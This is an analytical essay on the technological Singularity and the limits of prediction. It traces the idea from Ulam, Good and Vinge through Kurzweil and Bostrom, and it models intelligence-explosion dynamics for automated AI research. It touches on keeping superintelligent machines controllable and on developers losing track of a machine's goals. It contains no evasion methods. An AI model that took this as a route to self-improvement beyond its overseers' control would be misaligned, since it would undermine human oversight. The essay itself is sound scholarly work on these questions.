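# The technological Singularity as a limit on predicting what civilisations will do

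## Where the idea came from

The technological Singularity is the point at which a civilisation creates minds more capable than its own. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer who named the idea, claimed that once such minds exist and drive events, models drawn from human experience are no longer a guide to what the civilisation will do. Most discussion has concerned humans and computers, but the idea also covers a society on another planet that builds or breeds minds more capable than its own.

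A *superintelligence* is a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Singularity requires only a mind slightly better than its makers. A *prediction horizon* is the point in the future beyond which a given observer's models no longer narrow down what will happen. Forecasters with different models can have different horizons, but the Singularity, if it comes, will come on the same date for all of them. In these terms, Vinge's claim is that the prediction horizon of human observers lies at the Singularity or very soon after it.

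### Von Neumann and Good

Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in connection with technological progress in a memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, recalls a conversation with him about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster, and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

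That sentence is the only record of the conversation, which Ulam does not date. He puts von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks, but not this one, and he leaves it unclear which of the two men came up with "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline.

For two mathematicians the phrase had a technical sense. An essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. The function $e^{1/z}$ has one at $z = 0$. Come at zero along the positive numbers and the values grow without bound; come along the negative numbers and they shrink to nothing; come along the imaginary axis and they go round in a circle for ever. A page later Ulam writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort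 of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function from a region where one knows its values to places where one does not. The technique yields no value at an essential singularity. Ulam draws no link between the two images, and it would be rash to build a theory on them, but they do fit together: a man who forecast by extending the curve of history was talking about a place where the curve gives out. (The forecasts, by Ulam's account, were mostly right about the Second World War and wrong about the calamity that von Neumann expected almost immediately after it.)

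The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Vinge later read it as a remark about ordinary technical progress going very fast, and the wording supports this reading. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he granted that von Neumann had also foreseen an unknowable situation, but said they differed on the cause, which for Vinge is technology creating something smarter than humans.

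Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces that thought to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. In a first version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a many times more expensive one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, which Good defined in a note as one far faster than any before in any science.

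Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reduces this to three steps. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He then points out that designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine is thus the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this passage as the basic argument of the subject, though he uses "singularity" to mean the explosion itself.

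The middle step of Good's argument is true by definition, since "all the intellectual activities" includes engineering. Anyone who disputes the argument has to doubt that such a machine can exist or that each round of redesign improves the machine enough to make the next round possible.

Good said little about foresight. His abstract opens by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the same abstract, he says he expects his own theory of the brain to partly explain the first machine's behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was modest about predicting engineering principles, but he did not yet claim that nobody could foresee what a society containing such machines would do.

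### What Vinge added

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and published science fiction from 1965, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. One of his early stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by a link to a computer. Vinge offered the editor John W. Campbell a companion story about a human with superhuman intelligence, but Campbell turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

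Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he had first used "singularity" in the present sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He predicted there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In the 2001 interview, he explained why in half a sentence: the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". Vinge therefore linked smarter minds to unpredictability from the start, but he asserted the link more than he argued for it.

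Vinge set out the idea at length ten years later, in March 1993, as a keynote speaker at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium was meant to stimulate thinking about the science and technology needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years". Vinge said that a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth would come much sooner than that.

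Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
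- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was Vinge's main reason for expecting the Singularity within decades. He thought amplifying human minds was probably easier than building artificial ones from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Proof that digital computers can never think would rule out one route and perhaps weaken a second, but it would not affect the biological one.

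Vinge used an analogy to explain why this would change the pace of history. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from the lower animals, and they could use that speed to create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge wrote that people must discard their models at that point.

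"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote in his discussion of von Neumann. He thought that fast progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The biologist Gunther Stent had forecast a golden age of that kind in 1969, with progress coming to an end, and Vinge considered it the likely outcome if machines never became superhumanly intelligent. He also thought that Good had not taken his own idea far enough, because Good still treated the machine as a tool that might tell its owners how to control it. Vinge replied that it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

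Vinge then distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. The distinction matters for prediction because a person with enough time could follow the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind. If strong superhumanity is possible, there may be thoughts that a person could not follow even with unlimited time.

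Vinge cited his own field, science fiction, as evidence that the future was already becoming harder to foresee. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable beings millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to such beings soon, and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a post-human age. In *Omni* he had joked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. His later novels instead used a galaxy divided into Zones that limit how far technology can advance.

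The difficulty of writing novels set after the Singularity is weaker evidence about prediction than it looks. A novelist needs characters, motives and daily life in fine detail, and readers who can care about them. Vinge conceded the point about readers to Blaschke when he remarked that neither he nor his present-day audience was post-human. A forecaster may need to know much less, such as whether a civilisation will use more energy than it does now. Forecasters could therefore still answer coarse questions about the future well beyond the point where novelists have to stop.

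Vinge himself makes some predictions about what lies beyond the Singularity in the last part of his paper. He writes that strongly superhuman entities would probably be able to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, copy and merge pieces of a self, and grow or shrink their self-awareness to fit a problem. He inferred that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated and unchanging minds. He may be right, but he reached this conclusion about the era by reasoning from before it.

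### The metaphor and the exchange of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity tended to range so widely that they rarely examined anything closely. To remedy this, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson. Vinge answered each of them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Good, who originated the idea of the intelligence explosion, and Stent, the best-known prophet of the end of progress, were invited but did not comment. The exchange is still the most careful early criticism of Vinge's claim, and his replies contain clearer statements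 than his essays do.

The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that, in mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. For example, the function $1/x$ grows without limit as $x$ falls towards zero, and has no value at zero. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the equations lead to infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory no longer works there, and few believe the density is actually infinite.

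In his replies, Vinge described a singularity as a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. He accepted "prediction horizon", a phrase from another participant's classification, as part of what he had wanted to convey. He denied outright that anything becomes infinite. When the commentator Peter McCluskey objected that the name suggests infinity, Vinge agreed that this was probably its greatest weakness.

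When a smooth, simple model fails, people naturally look for a more complicated one, and physicists have spent decades looking for one that covers the centre of a black hole. Comparing the technological Singularity to a black hole gives no reason to think that such a search must fail. If humans cannot find a model that works beyond the Singularity, the reason must be something about superhuman minds, which the comparison with physics cannot explain.

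Vinge also reduced his position to two points. First, if technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible. Second, once such intelligence exists, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point includes a date, an explosion or an infinity. The second is also much milder than his 1983 comparison to a black hole, since "less understandable" can be a matter of degree. It concerns understanding progress, which is not quite the same as predicting conduct. A person who could never understand how a civilisation's new power stations work might still predict that it will build more of them.

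Vinge later used stronger wording. Five years later, he told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) he described events after the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Even in 1998 he admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but said that he had no decisive argument for it and found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible.

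Vinge noted that in his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could make an artificial mind equal to a human one, but the 1998 commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

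## Different things called the Singularity

Some of the disagreement in 1998 was about the word and not about the future. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and noted that Vinge's 1993 paper uses several of them. Most arguments about the subject turn on four:

- *Finite-time divergence* is a property of some growth equations, in which the growing quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. The equation must therefore fail before then.
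- *Accelerating change* is growth whose pace keeps rising, usually along an exponential curve, without ever becoming infinite. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.
- An *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback process, in which improved minds design still better ones.
- A *prediction horizon*, the sense closest to Vinge's, is the point past which a given observer's models are no longer any help.

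One could accept any of these four ideas and doubt the rest. Finite-time divergence is a property of an equation, and accelerating change is a property of a period of history. An intelligence explosion is a causal process, and a prediction horizon is a limit on what somebody can know.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools: Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon, his name for Vinge's view. He separated a core claim from a strong claim in each. For Accelerating Change, the core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, from which one can date future inventions fairly precisely. Sandberg arrives at the same three main groups. Neither author treats finite-time divergence as a separate school, and Sandberg remarks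 that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. It still needs attention because the name "Singularity" has led some critics to assume that the whole subject depends on a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical.

### The equation that reached infinity

One simple equation, which Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge, shows how divergence differs from mere acceleration:

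$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

Here $X$ is the growing quantity, $g$ is a constant, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly growth depends on the amount already accumulated. If $\varphi = 1$, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential and $X$ is finite at every date. If $\varphi$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With $\varphi = 2$ the fraction is one half, so a doubling that takes 34 years is followed by one of 17 years, then one of eight and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into 68 years.

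The best-known example concerns people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from the usual assumption of population biology, that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. They suggested that this might not hold for creatures that can communicate. Such creatures form coalitions, and a larger coalition may do better against nature than a small one. The growth rate per head, $a$, would then rise with the population $N$:

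$$a = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

Total growth is $a$ times $N$, so the population follows the equation above with $\varphi = 1 + 1/k$. The authors fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and found $k = 0.990$. That makes $\varphi$ very nearly 2. With their other two constants, the formula is:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

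The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

At the start of 2000, 26.87 years remained. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.990 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.88 billion for that date. The table compares the results for three years with rounded estimates of the actual population.

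| Start of year | Years left | Formula | Actual population | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.88 billion | 6.1 billion | 1.13 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 |

For about thirty years the formula predicted world population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. The formula implied that the rate would climb from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has mostly fallen since. Because a total responds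 slowly to a change in its growth rate, the formula kept matching the size of the population for more than two decades after it had stopped matching the growth rate.

A model by the economist Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, helps explain why the population trend broke down. In the model, output depends on technology and labour, and population always grows until output per head is back at subsistence. Technology improves in proportion to its present level and to the number of people who might have ideas. Together, these assumptions make population growth proportional to the square of population, which is almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted. The assumption about subsistence stopped holding when output per head rose far above that level and people used their new wealth for things other than larger families. As Cohen put it, "He didn't allow for the possibility that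 people might choose to have fewer children".

The paper's forecast was conditional, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prophecy. The subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the past, and the last part discusses how a society might keep its population steady by reducing the average family to just above two children. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* already told its readers that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complains that recent commentary has missed how tongue-in-cheek the paper was.

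The passing of the date also proves little by itself, given the margin of error. Moving the divergence to the latest date within that margin, with the other constants unchanged, puts infinity more than five years after the original date. But even that version predicts about 33 billion people on Earth in November 2026, when there are a little over 8 billion, and population counts had refuted the extrapolation long before then.

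Refitting the curve does not fix the method. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found the hyperbolic pattern only from about 1700, with the divergence now falling in 2030. The pattern may fairly describe a few centuries of history, but it is no reason to expect anything special in 2030.

Sandberg quotes a more useful way to read such dates from a 2001 paper by Johansen and Sornette, which says that singularities of this kind do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Population fits that description rather well, since its growth slowed half a century before the date in the equation. The date only limits how long the equation can hold, and doesn't show what will replace it. Nor does a divergence mean the replacement must be hard to foresee, and demographers could forecast population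 beyond 13 November 2026 without trouble.

Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown cancelled the singularity in that year. He suggests that AI could restart the loop of people, ideas and more people in another form, by turning money directly into researchers without anyone having more children. Growth could then again follow a curve that points to infinity at some date, but this growth too would have to slow before that date.

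### Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's horizon

Kurzweil's curves never reach infinity. In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he derives them from two assumptions. The power of computers, $V$, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, $W$. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of the computers available. In symbols:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V$$

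Substituting one into the other gives $dV/dt = C_1 C_2 V$, which is the case $\varphi = 1$, so computing power grows exponentially. Kurzweil added that the rate of growth had itself risen, with the doubling time of computer power shrinking from three years in the early 1900s to two around mid-century and one by the time he was writing. He called the result a double exponential, which grows extremely fast but is still finite at every date.

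Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies better tools for making the next. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new method replaces it and the growth continues. Kurzweil thought this continuity made the large trends very robust. He told More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, that two world wars and the Cold War had not put "the slightest dent" in them. He was therefore willing to name dates, such as 2029 for an understanding of the human brain detailed enough to recreate its powers.

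Kurzweil and Vinge both called their subject the Singularity, but Kurzweil predicts by extending curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, while Vinge claims that prediction fails at that point. Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, beyond the first smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. This forecaster contradicts Vinge by presuming to know what superhuman minds will have done. The forecast also contradicts Good, because it assumes that far better engineers will improve chips only as fast as human engineers did.

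Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon also conflict in their strongest forms. The claim that minds will improve one another until they reach physical limits is a substantial prediction about a civilisation after its Singularity. If nothing about such a civilisation can be predicted, that claim is unjustified too.

The core claims are much more compatible. Technology might have accelerated for centuries, people might use it to make minds better than their own, those minds might speed up progress further, and the result might be stranger than most science fiction. These claims are consistent, and Yudkowsky thought they supported one another. A contradiction arises when someone combines one school's precise dates with another's claim of total ignorance about the future.

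Kurzweil responded to the idea of a horizon by telling More that a "wall" would require infinite change, as at the centre of a black hole. Since growth stays finite, he argued, there is only a "surge", which looks like a wall to someone unable to keep up. This conflates infinite growth with a limit on prediction, which can exist even when growth is finite. A chess player cannot predict the next move of a much stronger opponent, for example, even though the opponent makes only one move at a time.

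Kurzweil's other reply is better. He argues that people will enhance their own minds as they go, so someone, possibly a superintelligence, will always understand the changes under way at the time. This could well be true, but knowing that somebody in 2049 will understand 2050 doesn't help a forecaster in 2002 predict it. The reply does show that a prediction horizon can move. More had made a similar point in his own definitions. As progress speeds up, people may see fewer years ahead, while the last date they can see still keeps moving later.

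### Bostrom's separation

In the exchange that Hanson organised in 1998, Bostrom separated three claims, which divides the subject more clearly than grouping people into schools does. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that there will be superhuman minds. *Unpredictability* is the claim that we know little about what the world will be like after that point, and that it is impossible to know.

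Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to expect extremely fast development, superhuman minds and unpredictable results, but that it was unclear which of these were part of the definition of the singularity. If the first two occurred but people had predicted the results quite well, would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one that Vinge was wrong about? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

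Bostrom thought it was harmful to make Unpredictability true by definition, as some authors had done. In his view, this created "a mental block". If the Singularity is defined as the point beyond which nothing is predictable, anyone who asks what might be predictable beyond it seems to have misunderstood the word, and a very strong claim goes unexamined. Bostrom also pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they could not tell how their present choices would affect it, and would have no reason to try to make it go well. He doubted that things were so bad, and offered some predictions of his own.

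In a passage that Hanson quoted to the mailing list, Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". He therefore expected speed but did not include it in what he meant by the Singularity. Hanson objected that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world at some time in the next billion years, and that Vinge's view was radical because it suggested that all this could happen within a few years. Later in the discussion, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

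That complaint is fair against Vinge's forecast, since a forecast of fast change needs its own argument, but it has less force against a definition. A thin definition leaves out the interesting claims, so people can test them one at a time. It also helps show which claims an objection would affect. For example, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that machines able to improve themselves will soon be vastly more intelligent than a typical person, because it needs implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, that weakens the case for an intelligence explosion but leaves open whether people could predict the conduct of superhuman minds that took a century to arrive.

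### Hard cases

In 1998, Bostrom considered a civilisation that learns to assemble almost anything atom by atom but whose cleverest minds are still ordinary people. He expected very fast progress by present standards, but no singularity, because designing complex machines would still be an enormous job for human engineers. Vinge agreed. Such a civilisation could still show Kurzweil's accelerating change in full, and its growth could for a while follow a curve that points to infinity, as the human population did before 1960.

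Such a civilisation might not be able to predict very far ahead, because rapid change, as well as superhuman intelligence, can cause a prediction horizon under Sandberg's entry for the term. But when speed is the only problem, as with Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, more forecasters or faster calculation would let it predict further ahead.

Superhuman minds could arrive gradually, without an intelligence explosion, a divergence or even accelerating change. Sandberg gives the simplest possible model of this, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays at a constant level $X$, while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, $Y = a + bt$, and overtakes it at $t = (X - a)/b$. The overtaking may still look sudden, because people notice differences near their own level more readily than differences far below it.

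Vinge counted slow arrivals. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft one that takes years and whose beginning and end may be open to dispute. Both were transitions through the Singularity, and he much preferred the soft kind. His reason for expecting a horizon depends on what the new minds are like and not on how quickly they turn up, so it would apply to either. A soft takeoff would, however, give people time to study the early superhuman minds and revise their models, and some of them might see further as a result. (The word "slow" needs care here. AISafety.info, an introductory guide to AI safety, points out that the researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that nevertheless ends in hyperbolic growth. By "slow" he means that the change is continuous, and it can still become very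 fast.)

A superintelligence with known and stable goals is the hardest case for definitions of the Singularity that require unpredictability. Suppose its makers gave it an aim and have good evidence that it still holds that aim. They can then foresee in broad outline what it will bring about, though not how, and they might not understand its inventions at all. By Good's standard and by Bostrom's Superintelligence claim, an enormous change has taken place. Yet if the word means a point beyond which nothing is predictable, this civilisation has not had a Singularity, and it could have one later just by losing track of its machines' goals. It is much more natural to say that the civilisation has passed its Singularity and can still predict some of what follows.

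In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that things were so far "much less weird" than one might expect. In Yudkowsky's scheme "event horizon" names Vinge's view, but Altman cannot have meant that prediction had become impossible, because most of what follows is prediction. The commentary *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes the essay as a forecast with a timeline, based on several simultaneous feedback loops in which AI improves research, which yields better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading,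 Altman was announcing the start of a mild intelligence explosion. His metaphor uses a different feature of black holes from the one that interested Vinge, namely that nobody who crosses an event horizon can come back, though the crossing itself may feel like nothing in particular.

A year later Altman went further and said in an interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark and contrasted it with Kurzweil's version, which the article describes as technological progress becoming impossible to predict. That idea is Vinge's, and Kurzweil himself has published dated predictions for decades. An industry analyst in the same article rejected Altman's claim by a third standard, which requires AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The three were using the word in different senses. Altman's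 remark may be true if he means that self-improvement has begun, and false if he means that minds more capable than ours in general already exist.

Some people have stopped using the word because of this confusion, and AISafety.info says it is no longer much used among researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions. But we still need a name for the event in which a civilisation creates something more intelligent than itself, so that we can ask what happens to foresight then. This report uses "the Singularity" only for that event, whether it comes quickly or slowly, and with or without an intelligence explosion. The claim that the civilisation's behaviour then becomes unpredictable is separate from this definition and may be false.

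## The intelligence explosion

A civilisation could pass its Singularity slowly, with each generation of minds only a little better than the last. People who expect a sudden transition usually rely on the intelligence explosion that Good described. Recent work on this process mostly concerns AI software, where the feedback could be quickest and researchers have some data.

### How the loop works

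Suppose AI systems can do all the research that goes into making better AI systems. They try new training methods, data and code, and some of these work. The developer can then run more automated researchers on the same computers, or train more capable ones. These researchers find further improvements, and the cycle repeats. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a developer can use a better system almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

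The workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computers to produce about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a researcher's day of work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

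Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to show how progress could speed up or slow down. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

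If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the previous one.

### The simplest model

A continuous version of the loop has the same form as the equation that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population, with capability, $C$, in place of the number of people:

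$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^p$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $p$ corresponds to the earlier $\varphi$. If capability starts at 1, the solution is $e^{kt}$ when $p = 1$, and otherwise

$$C(t) = \left[1 + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

The table gives the results for $k = 0.5$ a year.

| Years | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
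| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | diverges |

When $p$ is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. When $p = 1$, it doubles about every 17 months. When $p$ is above 1, the curve diverges after $1/((p-1)k)$ years. This time is four years for $p = 1.5$ but 20 years for $p = 1.1$, so a small error in $p$ can shift the date by many years.

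After one year the highest of the three curves is only 14 per cent above the lowest, so anyone with noisy measurements would struggle to tell which one the civilisation was on.

The exponent $p$ bundles together two effects, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates. He starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} C^{1-\beta}$$

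$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The value of $\lambda$ measures the return on extra labour. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The value of $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, $L$ is proportional to $C$, and substituting one for the other gives

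$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

So $p$ is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists often report the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ instead and call it the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and it is above 1 whenever $p$ is. In Forethought's toy example, $\lambda$ is 1, and $p$ is about 0.4 in the slowing case and 1.4 in the accelerating one.

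A continuous equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite at any date, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite time. In the example with $p = 1.5$, if improvements arrive once a year, capability still grows faster than exponentially, but it is 8.8 after four years, when the continuous version diverges, and 72 after six.

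Divergence requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord illustrates this with an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined artificial researchers who keep doubling computer speed at regular intervals of their working time. Each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, so if the first takes two years, the second takes one, and the whole series is complete after four. In practice, some step would stop getting shorter. A civilisation that improved its minds by breeding or altering its children would reach that limit very early, because children have to grow up before they can do research.

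### Reasons to expect a high exponent

Good's argument is a reason to think that the loop can close, but it constrains $p$ very little, because an ultraintelligent machine that designs a better machine is compatible with any of the three curves.

Chalmers set out the argument more carefully, in three premises. There will be AI at the human level; if there is, there will be AI above the human level, which he calls AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he excludes cases where a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest prevents them. The third premise rests on his proportionality thesis, which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems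 they can design.

This requires a weaker condition than $p > 1$. If every generation improves on its parent by at least some fixed amount, the series passes any given level after enough generations, even if the improvement is only linear. That could take a weekend or a thousand years, depending on how long each generation takes.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each step might be smaller than the last, so that the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum size for the steps. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether the assumption is true. Chalmers defends it by arguing that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the things designed, and that more intelligent systems will find new methods as well as extend old ones. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, and he was mildly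 disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher put to him after a talk at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns, and that a defender of the original argument can say that AI design differs in this respect. I think this is the right place to look for the difference, because a software designer, unlike a teacher, can change the learner itself.

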